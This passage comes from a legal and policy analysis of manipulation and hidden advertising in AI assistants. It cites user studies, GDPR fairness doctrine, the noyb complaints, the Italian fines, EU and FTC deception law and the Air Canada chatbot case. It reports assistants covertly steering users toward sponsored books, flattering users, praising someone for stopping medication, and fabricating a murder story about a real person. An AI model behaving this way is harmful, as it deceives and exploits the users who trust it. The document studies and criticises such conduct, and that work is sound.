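Users can expect advertising in AI assistants' answers without finding it acceptable. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes an exploratory survey of 48 people from April 2025. Of these, 56.3% expected advertisements to appear inside assistants' answers within a year, and 12.5% did not. Only 4.2% rated such advertisements as acceptable, while 64.6% rated them as unacceptable. So at least half of the sample expected a practice that they did not rate as acceptable. The survey is too small to show how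 common this view is, but it does show that researchers can measure what users predict separately from what they find acceptable by asking a question about each.

Users of companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, may expect something other than neutrality. A report by a Sciences Po law clinic and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, cites a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology. Nearly one in five teenagers said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI system, though this doesn't show how many had one themselves. In the same survey, 42% reported AI as a friend and 42% reported its use for mental health support. A person who thinks of an assistant as a friend presumably expects it to take their side, and would feel wronged by a sales pitch for different reasons than someone who thinks of it as a reference book.

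Adults also seem to judge companionship separately. Zhou and colleagues asked participants how comfortable they felt using an assistant or a search engine for five kinds of health-related task. Emotional companionship was the only task for which they consistently preferred the assistant, and detailed information about its risks did not change this.

### Noticing advertisements

In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, someone asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the assistant adds a list of lamps to buy. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulative, and only one of those 31 preferred it. But they had an advantage over ordinary users, because they saw a neutral reply to the same question next to it on the screen and an interviewer was asking whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive.

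Participants in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues saw only one conversation, and did much worse. The researchers asked those who reported bias to name the promoted titles, and scored them by the proportion of those titles that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The average score was 17.9% when the assistant nudged people towards sponsored books, and 9.5% when the researchers also told it to hide this. Even with labels and an advance warning, the average was only 35.1%.

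Participants' main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place. Those in the nudged group who did report bias identified the books the assistant had been promoting with 80.1% accuracy. Hiding the nudge reduced the share of participants who chose a sponsored title from 61.2% to 40.7%, but this was still far above the share for the search page. A provider could therefore give up some influence in exchange for a much smaller chance of discovery.

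When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of warned participants willing to keep their book fell about as much as in the groups that had received no warning. This is a further reason to doubt that the warning registered, because participants who had taken it in should have learned little from the reveal.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment, found a similar weakness in labels. Sixty participants used a chatbot whose answers contained advertisements with a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored search results, and 29 of them neither noticed nor clicked on the disclosure. But in the chat logs of the whole study, roughly 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising. Some told it to leave the products out, and one asked whether it was a "spokesbot" for a brand it had mentioned three times.

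People apparently notice advertising that repeats itself or gets in the way of a task, such as a product link in a cover letter. A sponsored recommendation for a well-chosen novel does neither, so users may not notice it. Users can't object to steering they haven't noticed, so a provider can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that users expected what it did.

### When manipulation seems normal

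Some manipulative replies go unnoticed because they look like politeness. Only half of the participants interviewed by Shi and colleagues recognised excessive flattery as manipulative, and 56% recognised an answer padded to prolong the exchange. Those who missed these tactics often expected assistants to be agreeable or focused on whether the reply answered the question. Some noticed something odd but doubted their own judgement.

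In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the assistant praises their courage. One participant first called this reply "heart-warming", but felt it had deceived her after she read the neutral alternative, which advised talking to a doctor. A survey that recorded only her first reaction would have counted it in the provider's favour.

Other participants saw the manipulation and didn't mind. Participants recognised a manipulative reply in 310 cases and preferred it in 57 of them (18.4%). One user described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Others disliked the manipulation but doubted that users could do much about it. Someone who enjoys flattery and someone who dislikes it but has given up objecting might both say in a survey that they expect it.

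The percentages are rough, because the paper reports an overall recognition rate of 82.9% but also says that participants recognised an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or about 68%. The participants were also young, and many studied computing or design. The interviews are better evidence of why people accept manipulative replies than of how many people do.

Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge were not clearly related to how many patterns they recognised. Knowing how a language model works may help someone question its factual claims but not help them notice when it flatters them.

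### Do warnings change anything?

Most assistants display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether such a warning affects decisions. They asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. The students changed their answer 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

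The title slightly overstates the result. The odds of changing an answer were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little excessive trust for a warning to correct.

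*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a more encouraging result on one task. Its 400 participants answered difficult questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some received guidance without a direct answer.

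These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally also less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer helped participants tell the two apart, and only on the law school questions. Users who become warier of everything an assistant produces expect less of it, but their expectations aren't necessarily more accurate.

More detailed warnings have a clearer effect on what people believe. Zhou and colleagues compared the standard line with a series of cards that explained particular risks and gave examples. Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 among the 116 participants who saw only the standard line and 2.73 among the 384 who saw cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust further than general ones, but explaining how language models produce errors made no clear difference.

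Overall, the cards did not make participants more confident about when to rely on an assistant. Those who knew more about AI were more confident after reading them than similar participants who had seen only the standard line. Those who knew less lost more trust, without a matching change in confidence. The study measured attitudes within a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would later use assistants differently. Every group also saw some kind of warning, so the study can't show the effect of the standard line alone.

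Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* asked for information that the standard warning leaves out, including how often AI is wrong and exactly how to check it. A provider could supply both, at least for common types of question. These experiments give little reason to assume that users understand a risk just because a sentence at the bottom of the screen mentions it. Whether any warning reduces the provider's legal duties to its users is a separate question.

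### Can expectations serve as a benchmark?

A benchmark should not change whenever the developer it constrains redesigns its product. Judging by surveys around the *Riley* ruling, formal announcements seem to change people's expectations little, but product design may change them more. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which human-like voices, first-person phrasing and expressions of empathy made a system seem more accurate and less risky, although the quality of its information had not changed.

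Removing warnings may work in a similar way. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more. This is an expert's opinion about companies' possible motives, and the trial with medical students suggests that a brief disclaimer may not have restrained people much anyway. But if he is right, providers can raise users' trust without making their assistants more trustworthy.

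Such influence is less of a problem for the standard when it raises expectations than when it lowers them. A provider already has to live up to its advertising, and a warm, confident manner could raise expectations in much the same way. Most of these studies questioned or observed people only once, so they can't show how quickly flattery or sponsored answers would lower expectations. The user population is also changing. NORC found that use of AI for health information grew most among adults 45 and older and among first-time users, while much of the research on manipulation has involved younger and more experienced people.

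Users' expectations are also more widely shared on some subjects than on others. Studies using different methods found objections to commercial steering. Nearly all of the interviewees recognised the unrequested lamp recommendations as manipulative, most people in the small advertising survey rejected sponsored answers, and users who caught a chatbot advertising told it to stop. The samples are small, but the results are consistent, and the samples include people who predicted the practice. A regulator could reasonably conclude that users expect answers free of hidden promotion.

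Users agree much less about tone and memory. Some want flattery and others resent it, and a remembered detail can seem considerate or intrusive. An average of these views would describe hardly anyone. A provider could let users choose how warm their assistant is and how much it remembers, which would replace a guess about the typical user with each person's stated expectation. That would not settle the medication case, where the participant who liked the praise changed her mind as soon as she saw the safer reply.

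## Fairness in data protection law

A test based on expectations alone gives little protection to users who enjoy an assistant's flattery or have given up objecting to it. The fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR is broader. The regulation doesn't define fairness, but the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) describe it as a requirement that organisations should not process personal data in a way that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the person concerned. A provider can therefore break the principle without surprising anyone. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how national authorities intend to apply the regulation.

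### Procedure or substance

Lawyers disagree about how much the fairness principle requires. On a procedural reading, a company acts fairly if it collects and handles data openly, does what it said it would and respects people's rights over their data. On a substantive reading, the outcome must also be fair, so a company may not use data to take advantage of people even if it does so openly.

Suppose the provider in the laptop example had shown users a clear on-screen message in March saying that it would use what they said about money to decide which credit offers to show them. The user reads this and keeps using the assistant, which in June recommends the expensive laptop on an instalment plan. The user has little to complain about under the procedural reading, but under the substantive reading the provider must still justify using what it knows about the user's dwindling savings to sell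 them credit.

Some scholars, including Sarah Eskens, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, have read fairness as little more than a synonym for transparency. They point out that the GDPR never defines fairness and mentions it only alongside lawfulness or transparency. Häuselmann and Custers reply that a company can be completely transparent about using a discriminatory system without making its results fair. They add that the drafters chose three different words and spelled out two of them: lawfulness in Article 6, which lists the legal bases for processing, and transparency in Articles 12 to 14, which set out what companies must tell people. The EDPB has also treated fairness as a separate requirement in binding decisions on Meta and TikTok.

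The argument from the drafters' choice of words is weaker than the other two because, as Häuselmann and Custers accept, the GDPR's silence about fairness fits either reading. The EDPB's decisions matter more in practice because they show that authorities are willing to apply the principle independently.

Häuselmann and Custers borrow from other areas of law to give the substantive reading some content. They take three elements from consumer law: good faith, the absence of detrimental effects, and respect for people's autonomy. They also take competition law's ban on abusing a dominant position and extend it to inequalities of power. They add non-discrimination, attention to vulnerabilities, and accuracy, and say that the list may be incomplete.

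Good faith is probably the most useful of these for assistants. It means being fair, open and honest, and not taking advantage of another party's trust. The instalment recommendation fails this test because the user mentioned their savings to an assistant they thought was helping them. Häuselmann and Custers cite an allegation that Uber charged people more when their phone battery was low as an example of pricing that can seem unfair even when it follows the GDPR's procedures. An assistant that pushed harder whenever a user seemed rushed or anxious would be open to the same objection.

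The substantive reading makes it harder for providers to know in advance what the law forbids. Häuselmann and Custers regard this openness as an advantage, because judges can adapt a broad principle to technology that its drafters didn't foresee. That is a fair point about courts, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide now how an assistant should behave.

### The EDPB's elements as rules for assistants

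The EDPB lists fourteen elements of fairness, seven of which relate to honesty and manipulation. The table restates these seven as rules for assistants, staying close to the original wording.

| Element | What the EDPB asks of organisations | Corresponding rule for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Give people as much control as possible over the use of their data | Let users see, limit and delete what the assistant remembers |
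| Expectation | Process data as people reasonably expect | Use what users disclose only in ways they may reasonably expect |
| Non-exploitation | Don't exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities | Don't use a need or weakness against the user who has it |
| Power balance | Avoid imbalances of power, or recognise and counter them | Tell users when a stored detail or a commission shaped an answer |
| No deception | Present information and choices about data neutrally | Ask permission to store or use data without pressure |
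| Truthfulness | Explain how you process data, and do as you say | Answer questions about memory and data use truthfully |
| No risk transfer | Don't shift the risks of the business onto people | Don't make users bear the cost of the assistant's predictable failures |

Of the EDPB's fairness elements, non-exploitation translates most naturally into a standard for AI assistants. The EDPB words it as a rule about how to treat people, and someone reading a conversation could often tell whether the assistant had broken it. The expectation element also translates well, as long as the complaint is about what the assistant did with a detail the user disclosed. Extending it to an expectation of neutral advice requires a further step.

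The rule on truthfulness applies naturally to what an assistant says about data processing, but it doesn't reach much further. If a user asks "Will you remember this?" and the assistant answers no while the provider stores the message, the provider has misled the user about its processing. A model may lack reliable information about how its provider handles data, so the provider would have to supply it. But it is hard to stretch this rule into a general duty to tell the truth, because a false claim about a laptop's battery life doesn't misdescribe how the provider handles anyone's data.

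The "no deception" element has the same limit. The EDPB gives the example of a search engine company that wants more personal data for targeted advertising and must make the options to agree and refuse equally visible. An assistant may instead ask in conversation, where there are no buttons to compare, and saying "I could help you so much more if you let me remember this" may pressure people as effectively as a brightly coloured button. The rule still applies, but a tester would have to compare how the assistant describes the two choices instead of their size on a screen.

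The EDPB's autonomy element is about control over data. It is not a broader duty to let users make up their own minds, which would come close to a ban on manipulation. An assistant could let users delete every memory and still pressure them into buying things. The autonomy element that Häuselmann and Custers take from consumer law does protect people's decisions, so it better supports a rule against manipulation.

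Power balance is the hardest requirement to apply to an assistant's answers, because it concerns a whole relationship, and no single answer can correct an imbalance. Disclosing a commission might help a little, but most countermeasures would have to come from the provider. Consumer law has its own ways of dealing with such imbalances. The duty not to transfer risk can apply to individual answers, and European authorities have already applied a version of it to ChatGPT.

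### The ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate national investigations of ChatGPT, and published its preliminary views in May 2024. The taskforce's reasoning on fairness, quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, is that a company offering ChatGPT to the public should assume that people will eventually type personal data into it. The company therefore can't use its terms to make users responsible for complying with the GDPR, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) also reports.

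The taskforce's argument concerns the risk of breaking data protection law, but one could make a similar argument about the risk of bad advice. Providers know that many users will eventually act on an answer without checking it. If a provider releases the assistant anyway, it seems unfair to tell a user who relied on a wrong answer that they were advised in the small print to verify it. The taskforce doesn't go this far, and users should sometimes carry some of the risk. For example, someone who stakes their savings on a share tip after the assistant has plainly said it is guessing can't hold the provider responsible for the whole loss.

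The taskforce also considered accuracy. The GDPR lists accuracy as a separate principle in Article 5(1)(d), but Häuselmann and Custers count it as part of fairness. Under the EDPB's guidelines, personal data should be as accurate as its purpose requires. According to the law firm William Fry's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model and not to supply accurate information. A provider might try to argue from this that its duty of accuracy is very limited.

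The taskforce didn't treat purpose as decisive, because users may take invented answers for facts. It said that OpenAI must tell users that ChatGPT generates text from probabilities and that its output may be biased or made up. These notices help prevent misunderstandings, but the taskforce found them "not sufficient" to comply with the accuracy principle. It is much harder to say what would be sufficient, since assistants still make false statements and an authority can hardly demand that they make none.

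### Complaints about false statements

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has filed two complaints that test what the accuracy principle requires when an assistant invents facts about a person.

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT had given a false date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date, and the company had replied that this was impossible because it could block the information in response to certain prompts but couldn't correct it. The complaint also accused OpenAI of failing to disclose where the data came from.

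The second complaint concerns a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. By then ChatGPT was searching the web when asked about individuals, and it no longer repeated the story.

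Much like the taskforce, noyb argues that a company doesn't meet its duty to keep personal data accurate by warning readers that the data may be wrong. This seems right for Holmen. A warning under the answer might make a careful reader doubt the story, but someone in Holmen's town could still read it and believe it.

Correcting false information is harder. noyb argues that such information may remain in the system even if users no longer see it. That is plausible for a date of birth that the model learned from a faulty source. But the murder story may not have existed until ChatGPT generated it, so OpenAI might find no false record to erase. OpenAI could still try to make the model less likely to invent such things, and a sensible order would probably specify the steps the company must take and how it should test them.

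Neither complaint had led to a decision when noyb last updated its case records. In the first case, the Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, then concluded that it could not decide the case alone. The case reached a complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending near the end of 2025. The DPC also took the lead on the Norwegian complaint, which noyb listed as pending in January 2026.

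### The Italian cases

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further than the others. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform people properly, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Garante also criticised OpenAI for not reporting a data breach and not checking users' ages, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

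A court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. The court's reasons, published in May, deal only with jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). When a company has its main European establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on cross-border cases. The Irish DPC had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case over, and it didn't examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. It therefore annulled the fine without finding that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, and the questions about OpenAI's conduct are now for the Irish DPC to decide.

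The Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Luka had marketed Replika as a confidante that could improve users' emotional well-being, according to Legal60's *Italy's Garante Imposes $5.64 Million On Luka For Violating Norms*. In 2023 the Garante had ordered the company to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered Luka to make its data processing comply with the GDPR and reserved the right to investigate separately the legal bases for processing across the system's life cycle. No court appears to have overturned this fine.

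The Garante's Replika decision offers little guidance on how warm or persuasive a companion may be. The non-exploitation element might seem to fit the case well, since lonely people confide in a product whose maker profits from their attachment, but the Garante seems to have relied more on the lawfulness and transparency parts of Article 5(1)(a) than on fairness in its own right. The infringements listed in the EDPB's notice about the decision, *AI*, concern mainly the legal basis for processing, the information given to users, the amount of data collected and safeguards in the product's design. Article 5(1)(a) appears twice in that list, once next to the article on legal bases and once next to the articles on transparency.

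Formal decisions elsewhere have been scarce. As of March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators won changes by other means. Within weeks of the Garante's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check. The Irish DPC persuaded Meta to pause AI training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' public posts for that purpose. These interventions concerned data collection, training, information given to users or age checks, so they did not test how data protection law treats manipulative answers.

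### Pending amendments

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR's rules on AI. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not settled its own position by the following day, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and negotiations with the member states can start only once it has. The existing GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

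The most disputed clause would make it easier for companies to rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data for AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that member states still opposed the Commission's version in April, but the Council's October text contains a version of it as Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that under this article companies' interests in AI would in effect override people's rights automatically. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' duty to provide safeguards, but noyb dismisses these additions because both already apply. This is an opponent's reading, and negotiators may still change the text.

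If noyb is right, the clause would weaken the balancing test and, with it, the influence of users' reasonable expectations. It would not necessarily weaken the fairness principle in the same way, because on Häuselmann and Custers's reading a company with a legal basis must still process data fairly. The procedural reading would protect users much less, because a provider with a secure legal basis and a clear notice would already have met most of the principle's requirements.

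### Two identical replies

The fairness principle is of limited use against manipulation because it governs the processing of personal data. Suppose two people ask an assistant which laptop to buy. It recommends the same expensive model to both, ending with "You've got enough to worry about. Spread the cost over two years and forget about it."

One is the user who lost a job in March. The assistant chose those words because its stored memory of the user's savings suggested that the words would work. The other has never used the assistant before, and hears the same line because the provider has found that it sells instalment plans and the assistant gives it to everyone who asks about laptops.

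The tailored reply uses the savings in the same unexpected way as the earlier instalment recommendation, and it also exploits a need. This complaint is harder to make about the generic reply, because the assistant chose it without using any knowledge of the person. Yet the second user may also have just lost a job, and may buy the laptop on the same terms and for the same bad reason.

The law has good reasons to treat the tailored reply more severely. It uses what a person confided against them, and tailoring helps a provider find the people who are easiest to sway. But that doesn't excuse the generic reply. In the book experiment, the assistant steered most people towards sponsored titles within a single conversation, so a manipulative assistant may not need a long personal history of the user. A law that covered only tailored manipulation would give providers a reason to use the same manipulative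 lines on everybody.

### Is the conversation itself personal data?

One reply is that the distinction fails because the second user's conversation is personal data too. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) restates the GDPR's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, taking account of all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. A user with an account is identifiable. Their question relates to them because it reveals what they want, and the assistant has to process it to answer. The provider must therefore process the question fairly, even if it has no other information about the user.

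The Court of Justice has interpreted the definition of personal data broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. An assistant's remarks about a user's essay look very similar to those comments, so data protection law could cover some flattery. For example, an assistant that tells a student a weak essay is brilliant produces a misleading assessment of an identifiable person.

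The GDPR applies to most conversations with AI assistants. Exceptions include conversations with a model that runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing to the provider. The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that data which could identify someone would not necessarily count, but the member states rejected the change.

Even where the GDPR applies to a conversation, a manipulative answer breaches its fairness requirement only if the processing itself is unfair. On a broad reading, a provider that returns a manipulative answer has processed the user's question in a misleading or detrimental way. On a narrow reading, the processing is unfair only if the provider misleads the user about the processing or uses their data against them. The EDPB's general definition of fairness allows the broad reading, while its elements on deception and truthfulness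 fit the narrow one.

The broad reading would let data protection authorities police almost every dishonest sales practice online. For example, it would cover an online shop that shows a fake countdown timer to a logged-in customer, because the shop processes personal data to display the page. Laws often overlap, so this isn't a decisive objection, but a court might well hesitate to turn a rule about data into a general rule about honest selling.

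A workable middle position would depend on whether the user's data affected the manipulation. A tester could ask the assistant the same question with different personal details and see whether the answer changed. The tailored reply would fail this test, unlike the generic one. The test would also detect manipulation that uses no stored history. For example, suppose a user sends short, panicky messages at two in the morning saying they need a laptop for an interview. If the assistant responds by pressing the instalment plan harder, it has used personal data from the current conversation to exploit them.

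On this approach, fairness covers manipulation that adapts to the person, whether the assistant learned about them months ago or a minute ago. It does not cover a sales line used on everyone, except perhaps on a contested broad reading. The accuracy requirement is similarly limited to information about the person. Holmen could invoke it because the false story was about him, but a user told that a laptop's battery lasts twenty hours when it lasts six could not, because the false claim is about the laptop.

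## Misleading statements and omissions as a test of honesty

The false claim about the laptop's battery falls more naturally under consumer law. European and American law both forbid traders to mislead people about what they sell, whether or not personal data was involved. Both are much stricter than a rule against lying, because a trader can break them unintentionally, without saying anything untrue, or by keeping quiet.

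### The European test

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) deals with misleading actions in Article 6 and misleading omissions in Article 7. A commercial practice is a misleading action if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains false information, or it is likely to deceive the average consumer in some other way, including through its overall presentation, even if every fact in it is correct.
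2. The falsehood or deception concerns a subject on the directive's list, such as the product's main characteristics, its price, the trader's motives or qualifications, or sponsorship.
3. It causes the average consumer to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise, or is likely to do so.

Because of the last condition, a false statement is not enough by itself. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), as Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) note in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*.

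A trader misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission is likely to change that decision. The same rule applies if the trader hides the information, words it unclearly, gives it too late, or fails to reveal a commercial purpose that isn't obvious from the context. Courts make allowances for media with little space or time. A voice assistant might have a slightly stronger claim to this allowance than a text assistant, which could easily add a sentence about its commission to a long product recommendation.

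An authority can stop a misleading practice without proving that the trader intended to mislead anyone, was careless or caused a loss. It can also make the trader produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. For practices on the directive's blacklist, such as falsely saying that an offer is about to end, the authority doesn't have to examine the effect on consumers' decisions.

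### The American test

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress that summarised decades of cases, gives three elements:

1. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product.

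The agency doesn't have to prove intent or find an actual victim. Evidence of intent still helps its case, because the agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it.

The FTC judges the overall impression, or what one court called "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The label on Listerine mouthwash, for example, said it killed germs by the million, next to a mention of colds and sore throats. The agency found that the two phrases together implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds, although neither said so.

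Silence can mislead in a similar way. A car dealer sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing earlier uses that might have reduced their value. The price and the setting led buyers to assume the cars had no such history. The FTC's definition of a misleading omission includes failing to disclose information needed to keep a "reasonable expectation or belief" from being misleading.

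The agency sometimes wants evidence that people hold the expectation. It once dismissed a case about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its staff hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. This ties the American test for omissions fairly closely to what consumers predict. If most users came to assume that assistants take commissions, a provider could argue that its silence no longer misled them. That argument is weaker under Article 7 of the European directive because the article depends on what the average consumer needs to know.

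A trader isn't responsible for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But under the FTC's standard, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The European test is how the average consumer would typically react, so the American test may be somewhat more protective when an assistant's answer misleads only some of its users.

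### Cognitive bias and *Compass Banca*

Both tests use an imagined consumer, and the outcome depends on how alert that consumer is. An assistant would rarely mislead a consumer who calmly checked every answer. In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether European law assumes such a consumer.

Compass Banca offered customers an insurance policy when they came to sign for a personal loan. The insurance covered risks unrelated to the loan, and customers were free to refuse it. The Italian competition authority found that customers widely saw the loan and the insurance as one inseparable offer. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank considered this disproportionate and proposed other measures, which the authority rejected. In 2019 the authority fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

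*Who is the average consumer?* (2024) explains that the Court kept the usual definition of the average consumer but interpreted it fairly realistically. Being "reasonably well-informed" means knowing what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of a particular transaction. A consumer can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still have cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. But a risk of bias alone doesn't make a practice unfair. An authority must establish that the practice, in its specific circumstances, could materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant person.

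The Court said that the bank did not exert the pressure required for an aggressive practice merely by presenting the two offers together. Presenting them together could still be misleading if customers concluded that they needed the insurance to get the loan. Relevant circumstances included borrowers' need for money, the complexity of the contracts and the short time they had to decide. The Court left the final assessment to the Italian judges.

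Hinrichs and De Hert describe the judgment as a cautious update. They think the threshold for proving distortion is rather high and expect courts in different countries to apply it differently.

The judgment makes it harder for a provider to argue that an observant user would have checked an assistant's fluent, confident answer. But an authority would probably need more than a general study showing that people trust AI too much. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closer, because it measured how one specific practice changed people's choices. The Court's point about details of the transaction may help users just as much. The average consumer may know that AI companies earn money from advertising but not know that the company earns a commission on a particular answer about a laptop.

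Some users are easier to mislead than the average consumer. The current directive protects groups who are foreseeably vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the test is a practice's effect on an average member of the group. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend this protection to people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune. The laptop buyer who lost a job in March might qualify under the proposed act, though probably not under the current directive.

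### An invented fact

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a laptop's battery lasts twenty hours, a figure the model made up. The battery actually lasts six. In Europe, this is false information about a main characteristic of the product, and a customer who travels often might well buy the laptop because of it. In the United States, it is an express claim about performance, which the FTC presumes to be material. The shop can't defend itself by showing that nobody intended the error.

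The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a similar case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, but its answer linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt booked flights for about C$1,630 and applied in time, but the airline refused to pay.

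Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot provided. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the company's website. It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

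The decision is a limited precedent. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Air Canada also referred to contract terms without producing them, which leaves open whether a clear term would have protected it. The chatbot was describing the airline's own policy, which customers would naturally trust it to get right. A general assistant describing another company's laptop is in a weaker position to know the answer, and its provider may gain nothing from the sale.

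Moffatt also had to prove carelessness, whereas a European authority can seek to stop a practice without proving it. This difference seems sensible, because correcting a chatbot under an order burdens a blameless company less than compensating every customer for their losses.

Many of the facts that assistants invent have nothing to do with a purchase. If an assistant gives a student the wrong date for a battle, neither test is likely to help. The Digital Fairness Act would count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, but it is hard to argue that a single wrong date keeps anyone using an assistant. It is also unclear whether an assistant's answer counts as its provider's commercial practice.

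American authorities have mostly acted against providers' own advertising, which is easier to challenge. In 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was only 53% accurate on general text. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a system for summarising patients' records, over its claims about how rarely the system produced made-up information.

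Under the FTC's approach to advertising, an objective claim also implies that the advertiser has some basis for it, and the advertisement is deceptive if there is none. By the same reasoning, an assistant that says "the battery lasts twenty hours" implies that it found the figure somewhere. If it has no source, it could say that it couldn't find a figure but that similar laptops usually last about eight hours. That answer might also be wrong, but the user would know how much to rely on it.

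### An undisclosed paid recommendation

An assistant that promotes a novel without disclosing the sponsorship hides a commercial purpose, which Article 7 of the directive covers, and gives a misleading picture of its motives, which Article 6 covers, even if everything it says about the book is true. The blacklist also bans paid promotion in the media's editorial content unless the trader makes the payment clear. An assistant's answer looks much like editorial content to the reader, though a court might hesitate to call a private chat "media".

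American law leads to a similar result. The FTC's (2016) policy statement applies the agency's general deception test to advertisements whose format disguises what they are. The 1983 statement also covers opinions, which are deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold them or misrepresents their basis. It is hard to say whether a language model honestly holds an opinion, but a tester can often find out what its recommendations depend on. If the assistant says "I chose this because you like slow-burning mysteries", but its choice changes when the payment stops, it has misrepresented the basis of its advice.

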